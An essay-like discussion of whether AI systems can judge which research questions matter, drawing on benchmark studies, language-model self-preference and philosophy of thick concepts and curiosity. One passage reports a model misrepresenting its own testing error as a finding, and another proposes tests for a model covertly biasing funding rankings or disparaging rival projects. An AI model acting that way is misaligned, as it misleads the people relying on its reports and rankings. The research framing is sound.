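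To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A judge model then checks, heading by heading, whether a published paper matches any of the five proposals most like it. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction p of human papers match a similar human paper under a heading, that heading's weight is −log₂ p. Among machine learning systems papers, p is 28.3% for problems and 4.0% for approaches, so a matching approach counts about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

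The human level comes from running the same calculations on the 2026 papers, comparing each paper with the others. On average, the agents reached about 26% of this level for citations and 18% for ideas. The 18% is a share of a human level that is itself only 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area. Researchers seldom duplicate one another's work. In code generation, for example, the human papers scored 11.25%, and proposals by Claude Haiku 4.5 on assigned topics scored 1.81%, about a sixth as much.

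Researchers had one advantage unrelated to taste. Someone writing in June 2026 could respond to a paper from January, whereas the agents could search nothing later than 2025. This probably explains some of the gap. Still, four of the six models were released in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the later papers, yet they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models did (14% of the human level against 26%). The number of proposals doesn't explain the gap. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged some groups of proposals by up to 17 times, to equal the number of human papers, the scores levelled off far below the human ones.

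The agents matched human researchers more closely on broad directions than on particulars. In research on automating science, one group of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that could see topics and each other's earlier proposals covered nearly all of the human researchers' tasks and methods, but only about half of their combinations of task and method. The group's proposals seldom matched a specific human problem and almost never matched a human research plan. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a different pattern in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but most of them failed to pick better questions. Where models fall short may therefore depend on the field, or on whether one compares them with a community or with one distinguished researcher.

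### What the blinded reviewers added

A low match could mean that the agents had found good questions nobody had taken up yet, or that their questions were poor. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49.5 overall and the proposals 38.5. The gap was widest for expected success, where the papers scored 70.7 and the proposals 50.4. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 46.6 on expected success, compared with 54.2 for those that matched one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities.

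That conclusion seems too strong if it is meant to cover significance. Contribution is the rating closest to significance, and the unmatched proposals scored 45.1 on it, compared with 45.5 for the matched ones. Reviewers evidently doubted that the unmatched projects would work, but they didn't think the projects would contribute less if they succeeded. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers took 86% of the proposals for AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers.

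The reviews also make it harder to treat matching as a measure of good judgement, because Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model and received the lowest ratings. Matching is better evidence of how far the agents' proposals depart from a community's habits. But a departure doesn't necessarily mean that an agent applies a different standard, because it may fail to generate a project that it would have ranked highly if shown it.

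### Preferring one's own work

A system that proposes and ranks research questions has to compare its own ideas with other people's. Language models that act as judges tend to favour their own output. Some of this preference may be justified because a model's own answers are sometimes better, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that a bias towards a model's own judgments remains after researchers account for the true quality of the responses.

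A ranker that favors its own research could distort a research agenda, because models' research still has serious flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recently tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of tests, reports that models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, a model allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it 
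presented these failures as a key finding about those models. If a ranker overrated follow-ups to its own pilot studies, money could go to investigating mistakes like this one.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* describes two things that could contribute to the bias if quality doesn't fully explain it. Models may prefer whatever is familiar, including their own writing. Or they may prefer a certain style and write in it for that reason, as a person might imitate an admired author.

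A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests a simpler explanation. To assess an answer to a subjective question, a judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the two. Two runs of one model will agree more often than runs of two different models, so the judge will tend to approve of its own earlier answers. If a model thinks that drug resistance is the most important problem in malaria research, it will propose work on resistance and later rank that proposal first. It can do this without being attached to its own work, and a person might do the same.

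Self-preference persists in more capable models. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Nearly half of the effects had largely disappeared, but judges' preference for their own output was one of only three that had grown stronger. Models' preference for AI-written abstracts had faded and then reversed. Self-preference in newer models is therefore more likely to come from something particular to each model, such as its style or opinions, than from a general preference for machine-written prose.

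Scientists have a similar tendency. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that 6,749 researchers rated ideas that language models had derived from the researchers' own papers, and favoured those that resembled their own ideas. Scientists have careers and pet theories to protect, but even one with nothing to gain would show some of this preference just by having consistent opinions.

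### Errors of modelling or early interests

These leanings can be read as modelling errors, where the system has a poor picture of what the group cares about and better data would improve it. Evans offers the best support for this reading. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, and telling a model to adopt a scientist's persona barely helped. But a fairly small model trained on the ratings beat the leading ones by up to 27% and matched the scientists' judgements about as closely as one would expect given how consistent human peer reviewers are. The choose-and-predict comparison also supports this reading, since the models were mostly wrong even when asked only what the authors would do.

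The other reading is that leanings are the beginnings of interests. Its defenders could point out that the leanings persist when order and wording change, that they seem to favour certain kinds of research, and that one of them has grown stronger as models have improved. A system might first judge some outcomes better than others and only later start acting to bring them about.

Stability is weak evidence that a leaning is a preference, because even a simple scoring formula can have a stable leaning. Several models diverged on the same pairs, which suggests a common source, perhaps similar training data, more than eight separate sets of wishes. On the present evidence, the leaning is more plausibly a false belief than a preference. However, Evans's result doesn't refute the preference reading, because training on human ratings could remove an emerging preference just as well as it could correct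 a false belief, and the two would look the same from the outside.

Researchers could get better evidence by testing separately whether a model can predict a group's choices and whether it ranks by them when told to. For every pair of directions, not just those where the model and the authors differ, they could ask the model which direction it would choose, which one the authors would choose, and how to rank the two by the authors' standard. If it predicted the authors' choices correctly but still ranked by its own, a failure to predict could not explain the ranking. Poor instruction-following still could, so this result alone would not establish an interest. To test for self-preference, researchers could rewrite a model's proposals in another style or attribute them to someone else. A preference that followed the wording would be a matter of style, one that followed the idea would suggest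 consistent opinions, and one that followed the name on the proposal would be harder to dismiss.

A model with an interest of its own would have most reason to bias a ranking when someone was going to act on it. Researchers could test for this by telling the model in some runs that its ranking will decide which projects get funding, and in others that they will discard it. A mere error should favour the same projects in both. A model might also take more care when money is at stake, so a change in its ranking would mean little unless it favoured the projects the model already overrated. If the model also found new ways to promote those projects after people corrected its ranking, such as by describing their rivals unfairly, more data about what people care about would probably not be enough to fix the problem.

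## Extending a value-laden standard from the outside

A ranker with no leanings of its own and an accurate record of a community's past choices might still misjudge new questions if it doesn't see the point of the community's standard. John McDowell gave the best-known argument for this in his 1981 essay *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. He was writing about moral words, but his argument would cover any term that people use to express what they value. If it holds for "deep", as scientists apply the word to questions, a preference model could fit every past judgement and still fail on the first unfamiliar case.

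### Thick concepts

Philosophers call concepts like *bad* "thin" because they evaluate an action without describing it much, and concepts like *selfish*, *cruel*, *lewd* and *tactful* "thick" because they do both. Calling an action selfish, for example, condemns it and also conveys that the person put herself ahead of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label "thick" to Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1985 that the use of a thick concept is guided by the world and also guides action. An act must have certain features to be cruel, and its cruelty is normally a reason not to do it.

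Of the words people apply to research questions, "deep" fits this pattern best. Calling a question deep is normally praise, but not every good question is deep. Finding out whether a cheap existing drug also prevents malaria could save many lives, but few people would call that question deep. The answer to a deep question has to improve understanding of other questions too, for instance by connecting subjects that seemed unrelated.

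"Fundamental" and "trivial" are less clear because they also have neutral uses. A physicist may call a particle fundamental just because it has no smaller parts, and a mathematician may call zero the trivial solution of an equation without criticizing it. People who object to a thick term can also accept its description without its evaluation. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "lewd" can agree that an act is an overt sexual display without condemning it. Similarly, a biologist might agree that a question concerns the smallest constituents of matter but deny that this makes it more worth pursuing.

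"Significant" is closer to a thin term, since it conveys that a question is worth pursuing but hardly anything about what the question is like. McDowell's argument can still apply to it. As Roberts (2011) points out in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, McDowell never distinguishes thick concepts from thin ones, and his argument concerns evaluation in general.

### McDowell's argument

McDowell was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who thought that the world itself contains no values for words to pick out. On their view, someone who calls an act lewd is responding to a neutral feature of the act and adding an attitude of disapproval. McDowell calls the separation of these two parts "disentangling". He imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider, who does not share the outlook behind it. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

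1. If the descriptive part of a value term could be separated from the evaluative part, an outsider could learn to apply the term without grasping its evaluative point.
2. An outsider could not learn to do this.
3. Therefore, the descriptive part cannot be separated out.

To learn the term, the outsider has to apply it correctly to new cases and recognise her own mistakes, which takes more than memorising a list.

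Premise 2 rests largely on intuition. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, calls the argument remarkably weak given how often philosophers invoke it. But he grants that the burden of proof lies with Hare, who has to claim that outsiders can learn every such term, while McDowell needs only one that they can't. One such term would settle little for someone designing a ranker, because even a proof that outsiders cannot learn "lewd" would leave open whether they can learn "deep".

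The conclusion is also too broad if it means that nobody can analyse a thick concept into separate parts. Roberts describes an analysis on which a tactful act has something to do with concern for other people's feelings and is good because of further features that the analysis doesn't list. This separates description from evaluation, but an outsider who knew only the description would not know which acts were tactful. On a similar analysis, a deep question in mathematics might be one that connects distant subjects in a way worth understanding. A ranker would then have to know which connections mathematicians find worth understanding. That is a fact about their interests, so a good enough model of those interests could include it.

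### Shapelessness

McDowell also suggests that an outsider would fail because the things a value term covers may share no similarity that can be stated in non-evaluative terms. Simon Blackburn named this idea "shapelessness". Margaret Little illustrates it with cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but the pain of a spinal tap is not. Roberts's example is tact. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, to stay and draw attention to oneself, or even to interrupt rudely if this saves the speaker from a blunder.

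Deep questions are at least as varied. Researchers might use the word for questions about how prime numbers are distributed, how one cell grows into an animal, or why strangers cooperate. These questions share no obvious neutral feature that sets them apart from shallow ones. Difficulty isn't enough to make a question deep, since counting the grains of sand on a beach would be very difficult.

Values can be shapeless and still depend on other facts. McDowell accepts that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. Likewise, if one question is deeper than another, something else about them must differ too. But the kind of difference may vary from one pair of questions to the next, so someone could read a complete list of the deep questions so far, each described neutrally, and have no idea which question to add next.

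Nobody has proved that value terms are shapeless. Roberts notes that McDowell doesn't claim to have done so, and that there is no decisive argument against shapelessness either. One reason for doubt is how closely people's judgements follow neutral information. In an example from *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, a chapter by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, someone learns that a person broke a promise and thinks the act wrong. She changes her mind when she hears that breaking the promise saved a life, and changes it back when she hears that many more people died as a result. If neutral facts change her judgement at every step, one would expect a pattern in how they do so. Tsu replies in *Shapelessness and predication* that the chapter gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness.

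For a machine, the answer may matter less than it seems to. According to Blomberg, Jonathan Dancy has argued that connectionist models, which represent the mind as a network of simple units, show how a creature could learn even a shapeless concept. A network learns without a definition, by adjusting its connections until its answers match the examples. It may then sort new cases by a combination of features that nobody could put into words. So the fact that people cannot say what cruel acts have in common is poor evidence that a network couldn't learn to recognise them.

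### Neutral words behave the same way

Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, separates two claims that are both called shapelessness. The weaker claim is that the meaning of a value term contains no neutral description of everything the term covers. The stronger claim is that those things share no neutral similarity, not even one that people might discover by investigation. Arguments about cruelty usually rely on the fact that every neutral description people come up with misses some of what the word covers. Väyrynen replies that many words cover things that descriptions avoiding those words miss, and that this has nothing to do with value.

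"Horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define. He argues that "painful" isn't an evaluative term, but that it seems impossible to specify what it covers without understanding pain. He finds the same thing in biology. A structure in an embryo can keep its role in development even when the genes or molecules underlying it change, so a description of them may fail to pick out the structure. At most, these cases show that we cannot replace one term with others.

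This reply removes one reason to think that values pose a special obstacle to machines, but it doesn't make the obstacle any smaller. A doctor who has never felt pain could learn from her patients which procedures hurt, and she might do well until she met one unlike any they had described. Her difficulty would have nothing to do with her values. If "deep" works like "painful", a ranker needs some understanding of depth whether or not depth is a value.

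Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, disagrees with Väyrynen about how sharply evaluative concepts differ from other concepts. He thinks there is a large grey area and suggests that even *similar* and *relevant* may count as evaluative. If he is right about those two, a ranker can't find the past questions most similar to a new one without relying on values. The question of how malaria parasites resist a drug resembles one about drug-resistant tuberculosis to a doctor, but an ecologist may think it has more in common with one about how insects come to survive pesticides. Choosing between these comparisons requires some idea of what the people concerned want to know.

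### Finding a neutral equivalent by experience

An outsider might still find a neutral description that happens to match the community's use of a term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which nobody could have made just by reflecting on the meaning of "water". McDowell's second premise therefore has to rule out discovery by experience as well as by analysis, which makes it harder to defend.

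A learner might find that mathematicians call a theorem deep when its statement is short, its proof is long and at least three other branches of mathematics use it. Suppose this rule fits decades of judgements. Then a computer proves a short statement by checking a million cases one by one, and three other branches use the result as they would use a table of values. Mathematicians might well refuse to call this theorem deep, though it satisfies the rule. The learner could add an exception after they objected, but would not have anticipated their judgement.

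One argument suggests that no record could ever rule out such failures. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. It comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another operation, "quus":

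x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

On that interpretation, the right answer is 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both operations, so your past use of the word doesn't determine which one you meant. A health charity's past choices are ambiguous in the same way. They may fit the rule "favour questions whose answers would help the most patients", but they will also fit a rule that does this for every disease known so far and puts questions about new diseases last.

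Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of unfamiliar cases doesn't show that a model has learned the rule for further ones. They also report that models trained on addition were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle without removing the collapse. Addition doesn't involve values, so these failures support Väyrynen's view that evaluative terms are not the only ones that are hard to apply to new cases.

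The sceptical argument does not count against outsiders in particular, because members of the community have also seen only finitely many cases, and those cases fit the strange rules as well as the sensible one. Blomberg adds that the argument seems to undermine McDowell's own first premise. Even if an outsider knew the neutral feature behind every past use of a term, those uses would not settle the next one.

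Kripke's answer was that a use of a word is correct if it survives correction by the community. Barman and colleagues point out that speakers are corrected like this all the time, whereas a model under test is compared with a fixed set of past judgements. People could reduce this disadvantage by continuing to object to the model's rankings and retraining it on their objections. The model could learn from these objections without sharing the outlook of the people who make them.

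### Understanding without sharing

McDowell's argument requires a competent user of a value-laden term to understand the outlook behind it, but not to hold that outlook. People often take the argument to show that an outsider must come to share the community's values. But the outsider he has in mind does not share the community's admiration and has not even tried to make sense of it, and about the lack of sharing he remarks that "there need be no difficulty about that".

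Hare overlooked this distinction when he replied to the argument. He imagined a hard-bitten man who recognises the qualities that people call kind but doesn't value them. When the man meets someone whose qualities are slightly different, he can predict that people who value kindness will call this person kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare simply assumes the qualities are neutral. Hare's man also relies on more than the qualities, because he predicts the word by first working out what people who value kindness are likely to value next. He understands an outlook that he doesn't share, so he isn't a counterexample to McDowell, but a ranker would need to make predictions in the same way.

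Williams allows that an outside observer, such as an anthropologist, can anticipate how a community will use its concepts without sharing its values, provided that she grasps the evaluative point of those concepts in imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* applies this to "chaste". The anthropologist has to imagine accepting the point of the word, at least while she works out what its users would say. She would not need to imagine this if neutral features alone determined what the word covers.

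Blomberg complains that nobody has explained how grasping a point imaginatively differs from accepting it while still being more than having a neutral equivalent. Kirchin offers at least part of an answer. He invents the concept "schmaboo", which resembles *taboo* except that it doesn't apply after dark, applies only to activities of physically disabled people, and carries the death penalty. An anthropologist would find the concept repellent and never use it sincerely, but she could still learn it because she already has concepts such as *taboo* and *blame* and knows what it is to treat some conduct as completely unacceptable. Kirchin thinks she couldn't learn it if she had to start from concepts like *table* and *chair*.

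In research, the difference between following a pattern and understanding its point would show up when circumstances change. Suppose researchers study how a disease varies with the seasons only because they hope for a clue to its cause. Once someone finds the cause, a ranker that had learned only that they value seasonal studies would keep recommending them. A ranker that had also learned the reason could lower its ratings immediately, without waiting for the researchers to lose interest, even if it did not care whether anyone recovered from the disease.

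A defender of McDowell could reply that this only moves the problem. "They want to understand the disease" is a neutral statement about some people, but the ranker still has to judge what would count as understanding it, and this may be as hard to specify as depth. The ranker might know how to describe what people care about without knowing what would satisfy them. This seems right, so besides a list of concerns, the ranker needs a way to work out what follows from them in a new case.

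### Running someone else's evaluations

The simulation theory of mind, developed by Alvin Goldman, Jane Heal and other philosophers, is one account of how people do this. On this theory, people usually predict one another by pretending to have the other person's beliefs and wants, reasoning from them as they would from their own, and treating the conclusion as a prediction. They don't usually apply a theory of human psychology. A chess player does something like this simulation when she asks what she would play from her opponent's side of the board, even though she doesn't want her opponent to win.

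Heal emphasises that predicting someone's conclusions about a subject involves thinking about the subject oneself. To predict whether number theorists would find a new conjecture deep, a ranker might have to work out what would follow from it and then consider how those consequences would look to someone who cares about prime numbers. The accountant who finds mathematics tedious could attempt the second step. She would probably fail at the first because she knows too little mathematics, not because it bores her.

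Simulation goes wrong when people let their own views into it. A chess player who loves sacrifices may expect too many from her opponent. The language models that Trehan and Chopra tested may have made a similar mistake when they kept choosing their own preferred direction after being asked to predict the authors' choice. Evans found that a scientist's persona barely helped, which also suggests that an instruction to pretend may not be enough.

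The theory also gives McDowell's side its best remaining argument. People can use their own minds to work out how others would judge something because their minds work in similar ways. Someone who had never valued anything might be unable to do this, however well she could describe what other people want. This would show only that a ranker needs a *capacity* to evaluate, not that it needs an interest of its own. The chess player judges positions for a side she hopes will lose, much as lawyers can state what the law requires without endorsing it.

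It is hard to tell whether language models have such a capacity. They learn from vast amounts of text in which people praise, condemn and give reasons, so they start with far more than *table* and *chair*. They might use this material to reproduce human evaluation step by step, or they might predict its results in some other way. For ranking, the difference would matter only if the other method failed on new questions where reproducing the evaluation would not.

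### Success in unfamiliar fields

The judge described earlier, which Tong and colleagues trained only on computer science papers, also got better at predicting citations in mathematics and physics. This is evidence that fields share something a system can learn from examples. It counts against the idea that each field's standard is closed to anyone who hasn't learned it from that field's own choices, and so might seem to refute McDowell.

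It isn't much evidence against premise 2, however, because the judge was not the outsider that McDowell described. Researchers wrote the abstracts it read, and they often explain there why a problem matters. The underlying model had also learned from a great deal of human writing before its citation training, including writing about mathematics, the field which that training left out. It may have succeeded *because* it had picked up something of the researchers' outlook. The judge was also predicting citations, which people can do to some extent by spotting fashionable topics.

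A better test would use cases where judging a question by its familiar features gives a different answer from judging it by the concern behind it. In a similar test for arithmetic, Barman and colleagues paired each of 214 school mathematics problems with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers, then asked models to state the general rule and apply it to the variant. For research questions, one could keep the wording fixed and change what people already know, for instance by adding that someone has just found the cause of a disease. Invented cases would be best, since a model's training data may include how the real ones turned out. Significance has no formula to check the answers against, so members of the community would have to judge the same cases without seeing the model's answers.

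Researchers could test premise 2 more directly by training a judge from scratch on neutral descriptions, such as the organisms, methods and quantities involved in each study. If it did as well as a judge trained on ordinary prose at extending a community's standard to new fields, this would be good evidence that the standard has a neutral shape that an outsider could find. If it did much worse, the neutral descriptions might have left out useful facts, so researchers would need to give both judges the same factual information. They would also have to decide which words are neutral. If Kirchin is right, even describing two experiments as "similar" may involve some of the evaluation they were trying to remove.

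## Whether choosing questions requires curiosity

An outsider may be able to understand a community's values without sharing them, but some philosophers think science requires more than this understanding. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that scientists tell interesting facts from dull ones by their emotional response to them. If he was right, a ranker with no curiosity would lack the ability it needs to judge which questions are interesting.

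### Polanyi's intellectual passions

One of Polanyi's examples is Johannes Kepler, who discovered that the square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Kepler announced the law in rapture and wrote that he would indulge his "sacred fury". In an extract from the book, INTERS's *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research* (1958), Polanyi argues that, besides expressing his own feelings, Kepler was asserting that the law was of immense interest to science, which could be right or wrong. Polanyi thinks that later centuries have proved it right.

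Polanyi calls such feelings intellectual passions. Their *selective* function is to pick out the tiny fraction of knowable facts that matter to science, and to separate the great from the slight. He says this depends on a sense of beauty that nobody can define dispassionately, and that inquiry without such passions would "inevitably spread out into a desert of trivialities". Their *heuristic* function is to drive people towards discoveries. According to infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he thought passions motivate the guesses and hunches of exploration. Their *persuasive* function is to drive a scientist, after a discovery, to win over colleagues who still see the subject in the old way and may not respond to formal argument.

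A ranker has little need for the urge to persuade. If it loved number theory and tried to persuade a malaria charity to value it too, it would be changing the charity's standard instead of applying it. The ranker does need hunches, because a question's worth depends partly on what the answer turns out to be. But a hunch that a drug trial will succeed is a forecast, and people can forecast well without wanting the outcome they predict. Polanyi's case against an incurious ranker therefore rests mainly on the claim that selecting questions requires curiosity.

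Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, divides the scientific value of a contribution into its accuracy, its systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of its subject matter. More of one can make up for less of another. He thinks physics has a less interesting subject matter than biology but makes up for it with greater accuracy and broader theories.

A contribution needs some originality and plausibility as well as scientific value. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it far more energy than anyone thought possible. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but didn't think them worth repeating. Polanyi thought they missed nothing. Their judgement was good, and it seems to have owed more to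 their beliefs about atoms than to any passion.

Passion also seems unnecessary for comparing the accuracy of two measurements or working out which results depend on a theory. It is more relevant to judging intrinsic interest, since living things are more interesting than inanimate ones only because people find them so. But a ranker could learn this fact about people without finding living things interesting itself.

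### Poincaré's sieve

The mathematician Henri Poincaré made a similar claim in *Science and Method* (1908). In a passage that appears in Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré*, he wrote that anyone can combine mathematical ideas in new ways, but that the possible combinations are infinite and most are of no interest. He concluded that "Invention is discernment, choice." He recalled suddenly realising, while walking on a bluff, that the transformations he had been using to study certain quadratic forms were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He believed that his unconscious mind had been trying out many combinations, and that his sense of beauty had let only the harmonious ones reach his conscious mind.

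In an extract published by The Marginalian (2012), Poincaré compares the inventor to an examiner for a second degree, who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier examination. On this view, the sense of beauty guides much of the selection before anyone has a list to rank. A system that ranks forty proposals from mathematicians receives ideas that have already passed this selection. A system that thinks up its own questions has to make that earlier selection too, so Poincaré's argument is a greater challenge to it.

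We may be able to say what the sieve selects for. *Poincaré's aesthetics of science* (Ivanova, 2017) reconstructs Poincaré's view of beauty in terms of simplicity and unity, which guide scientists towards understanding how phenomena relate. A system could look for simple ideas that connect distant subjects without taking pleasure in them, but, as with depth, it would have to know which connections mathematicians value.

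People can also find false ideas beautiful. Poincaré noticed that when a sudden insight turned out to be false, it would almost always have been elegant if true. Kepler delighted in his theory that the five regular solids fit between the orbits of the six planets then known, but it was wrong. So delight is at best a sign that an idea is worth pursuing, and there could be other signs.

### From selecting by feeling to needing feeling

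Polanyi's and Poincaré's reasoning can support an argument against the incurious ranker:

1. There are far more facts that people could investigate than facts worth investigating.
2. No explicit rule separates the two.
3. Scientists separate them by feeling, such as curiosity or a sense of beauty.
4. Therefore, separating them requires such feelings.
5. Therefore, a ranker that has no such feelings cannot separate them.

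The first three claims are plausible, but the fourth does not follow from them. A parent can detect a child's fever by feeling the child's forehead, but a thermometer can detect the same fever without feeling anything.

A defender of Polanyi could reply that a fever is a matter of temperature, whatever anyone feels, whereas nothing would be scientifically interesting if nobody were interested in it. Kitcher would agree with the claim about interest, since he makes significance depend on people's interests. But that claim shows only that somebody has to feel the interest. Jokes are funny because they amuse people, yet a comedy editor who stopped laughing years ago may still know which ones an audience will like. Polanyi also can't say that whatever excites a scientist is interesting to science, because he holds that passions can be wrong. If passions respond to a quality that a discovery may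 or may not have, something other than passion might detect that quality.

Claim 2, that nobody can state the rule, does not show that a ranker needs the feelings, because a system can learn from examples instead. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citations did so, and nothing suggests that it was curious about research. It did rely on the curiosity of the researchers whose citations it learned from, but defenders of modelling never claimed that a ranker could work out what interests people without evidence from people.

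Scientists rely on one another's judgement too. Polanyi himself says that they assess the depth of a problem primarily by their community's standards, and that none of them properly understands more than a tiny part of science. Each can judge some work in neighbouring fields, and chains of overlapping fields connect astronomy to medicine, so scientists can endorse one another's opinions at second hand. An astronomer may accept that a result in immunology is important without being excited by it. Someone in each chain presumably has to have been excited, but someone else can draw up the ranking.

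Feelings may be harder to replace when people choose their own research. Polanyi advises a scientist to choose a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for him, because this is "the line of greatest excitement" and will hold his attention best. That is a good reason to follow his advice when about to spend five years on a problem. Someone ranking problems for others doesn't need to stay interested that long, but should consider whether the researchers will. If a question bores everyone able to answer it, it may deserve a lower rank than its subject suggests.

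### Selecting by values one does not hold

Historians also have far more facts than they can use. The German philosopher Heinrich Rickert (1863–1936) wanted to explain how they could choose among those facts and still be doing science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heinrich Rickert* (2013), he distinguished valuing something from relating it to values. Historians who call Martin Luther a blessing or a misfortune for Germany are valuing him. Rickert says they will probably always disagree about that, but no historian who knows the facts could call Luther unimportant, because he plainly mattered to things that people generally value.

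A Catholic historian who regards the Reformation as a disaster, a Lutheran who regards it as a liberation, and an atheist who thinks both churches are mistaken would all give Luther a chapter. None of them would devote a chapter to what Luther ate on an ordinary day, unless the meal was connected to something people cared about. They can agree on this because, according to Rickert, history deals with values only insofar as people actually accept them, so the historian doesn't have to accept them too.

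The sociologist Max Weber adopted this idea, which he called value-relevance, from his friend Rickert. Weber thought that a culture's values help social scientists decide which problems to study, but that researchers should investigate those problems without judging whether the values are good. Most social scientists now reject the ideal of value neutrality. Hammersley (2017) argues that they do so largely because they have misunderstood Weber, whose position he finds mostly sound.

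If Rickert and Weber are right, people can choose what to study using values they don't hold, as an incurious ranker would have to do. But relating Luther to values shows only that he belongs in the book, not how many pages he should get compared with Johannes Gutenberg, who brought printing with movable type to Europe. To decide that, a historian has to weigh religion against the spread of knowledge. She could use the weights people gave them in the sixteenth century or the weights her readers give them now, and these might differ.

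Early critics objected that historians can't keep their own evaluations out of their work. Dewalque's bibliography of work on Rickert summarises a 1902 article in which A. Grotenfelt argued that historians in practice actively evaluate the facts. *Social Science, Value Free* recounts Weber's view that social science depends on people being "cultural beings", who take up an attitude to the world and give it significance. So it seems a historian has to care about something before she can begin.

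This objection conflates several kinds of caring. Luther would not be significant if nobody had cared about religion, but the people who cared could be his contemporaries rather than the historian. The historian also needs some reason to spend ten years in archives, but a salary might be enough. Rickert does require her to be committed to truth. He holds that all science presupposes logical values to which the investigator is committed, and that even accepting a statement as true is an act of valuing. On his view, the historian has to care whether Luther did what the documents report, but she doesn't have to care about Luther or his cause.

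### Whose curiosity a ranker would model

Kitcher makes curiosity one of the sources of significance. In a passage Magnus quotes, Kitcher says people expect others to see the point of certain broad questions, such as how living things grow or what the past was like, and describe those who don't as lacking "natural curiosity". He thinks people see the point of these questions partly because of human capacities and partly because of culture. Magnus gives the example of a child in a museum who looks up in awe at a fossil Tyrannosaurus. Research on dinosaurs may help geologists find minerals, but that is not why the child wants to know about dinosaurs. If Kitcher did not count curiosity as a source of significance, he would have to say that research is significant only when it serves a practical end.

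Magnus argues that curiosity is a problem for what Kitcher calls well-ordered science, which pursues the agenda that an ideal deliberation would choose. Kitcher has people in this deliberation vote first on which concerns to adopt and then, after hearing from experts, on which projects to pursue.

Ideal deliberation seems to work for practical concerns. Magnus imagines someone who likes bananas but has never heard of banana blight. She learns about it from farmers during the discussion, realises that it affects her too, and votes for research on it. Curiosity is less predictable. What students become curious about depends on their personal history and on how a teacher presents the material, and perhaps even on whether the class is before or after lunch and whether the room has windows. An ideal deliberation doesn't specify such details, so Magnus concludes that there is no definite fact about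 what its members would be curious about, and therefore no precise agenda for basic research.

He still thinks curiosity makes questions significant for people who actually have it. He suggests that Kitcher could leave basic research to whatever people happen to be curious about, or use the ideal only to criticise bad arrangements, such as when research on a mild complaint that affects a few people crowds out research on a severe one that affects many.

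Magnus seems right that the ideal gives no precise agenda, but it may still settle a good deal. Holding the discussion in a different room or after a later lunch might lead people to rank black holes above dinosaurs, but it would hardly make them want to count how often the letter "e" occurs in a university library, which is Magnus's own example of a trivial project. A ranker could imagine the discussion going many different ways and look for questions that nearly always do well. Having its own curiosity wouldn't help it rank the rest, because that curiosity would also be a product of accidents and would only add one more opinion to those it already had to consider.

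Ranking questions also requires deciding whose curiosity counts. In Kitcher's ideal deliberation, everyone in the community has a say. Polanyi wants scientific opinion to decide, and calls the aim of guiding science towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical". Museum visitors might most want to know what colour a Tyrannosaurus was, while palaeontologists might care more about how fast its bones grew. Perfect models of the two groups would then rank these questions differently. Narrowing the group may not remove the problem, since Fan and colleagues found that even two researchers in quantum algorithms had opposite preferences.

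Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas give a community good reason to tolerate researchers with unusual interests, but they don't show that choosing questions requires curiosity of one's own. Mendel published them in 1866, and they received little recognition until after his death. Magnus notes that ideal deliberators in the nineteenth century would not have chosen them. A ranker that accurately modelled what Mendel's contemporaries wanted to fund would have placed his work low, whereas Mendel was curious enough to do it anyway. But many people already wondered how children come to resemble their parents. The ranker would have lacked the knowledge that peas could help answer that question. Without that knowledge, a ranker with a passion for heredity would have overlooked Mendel too.

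### Wanting to know and judging that others want to know

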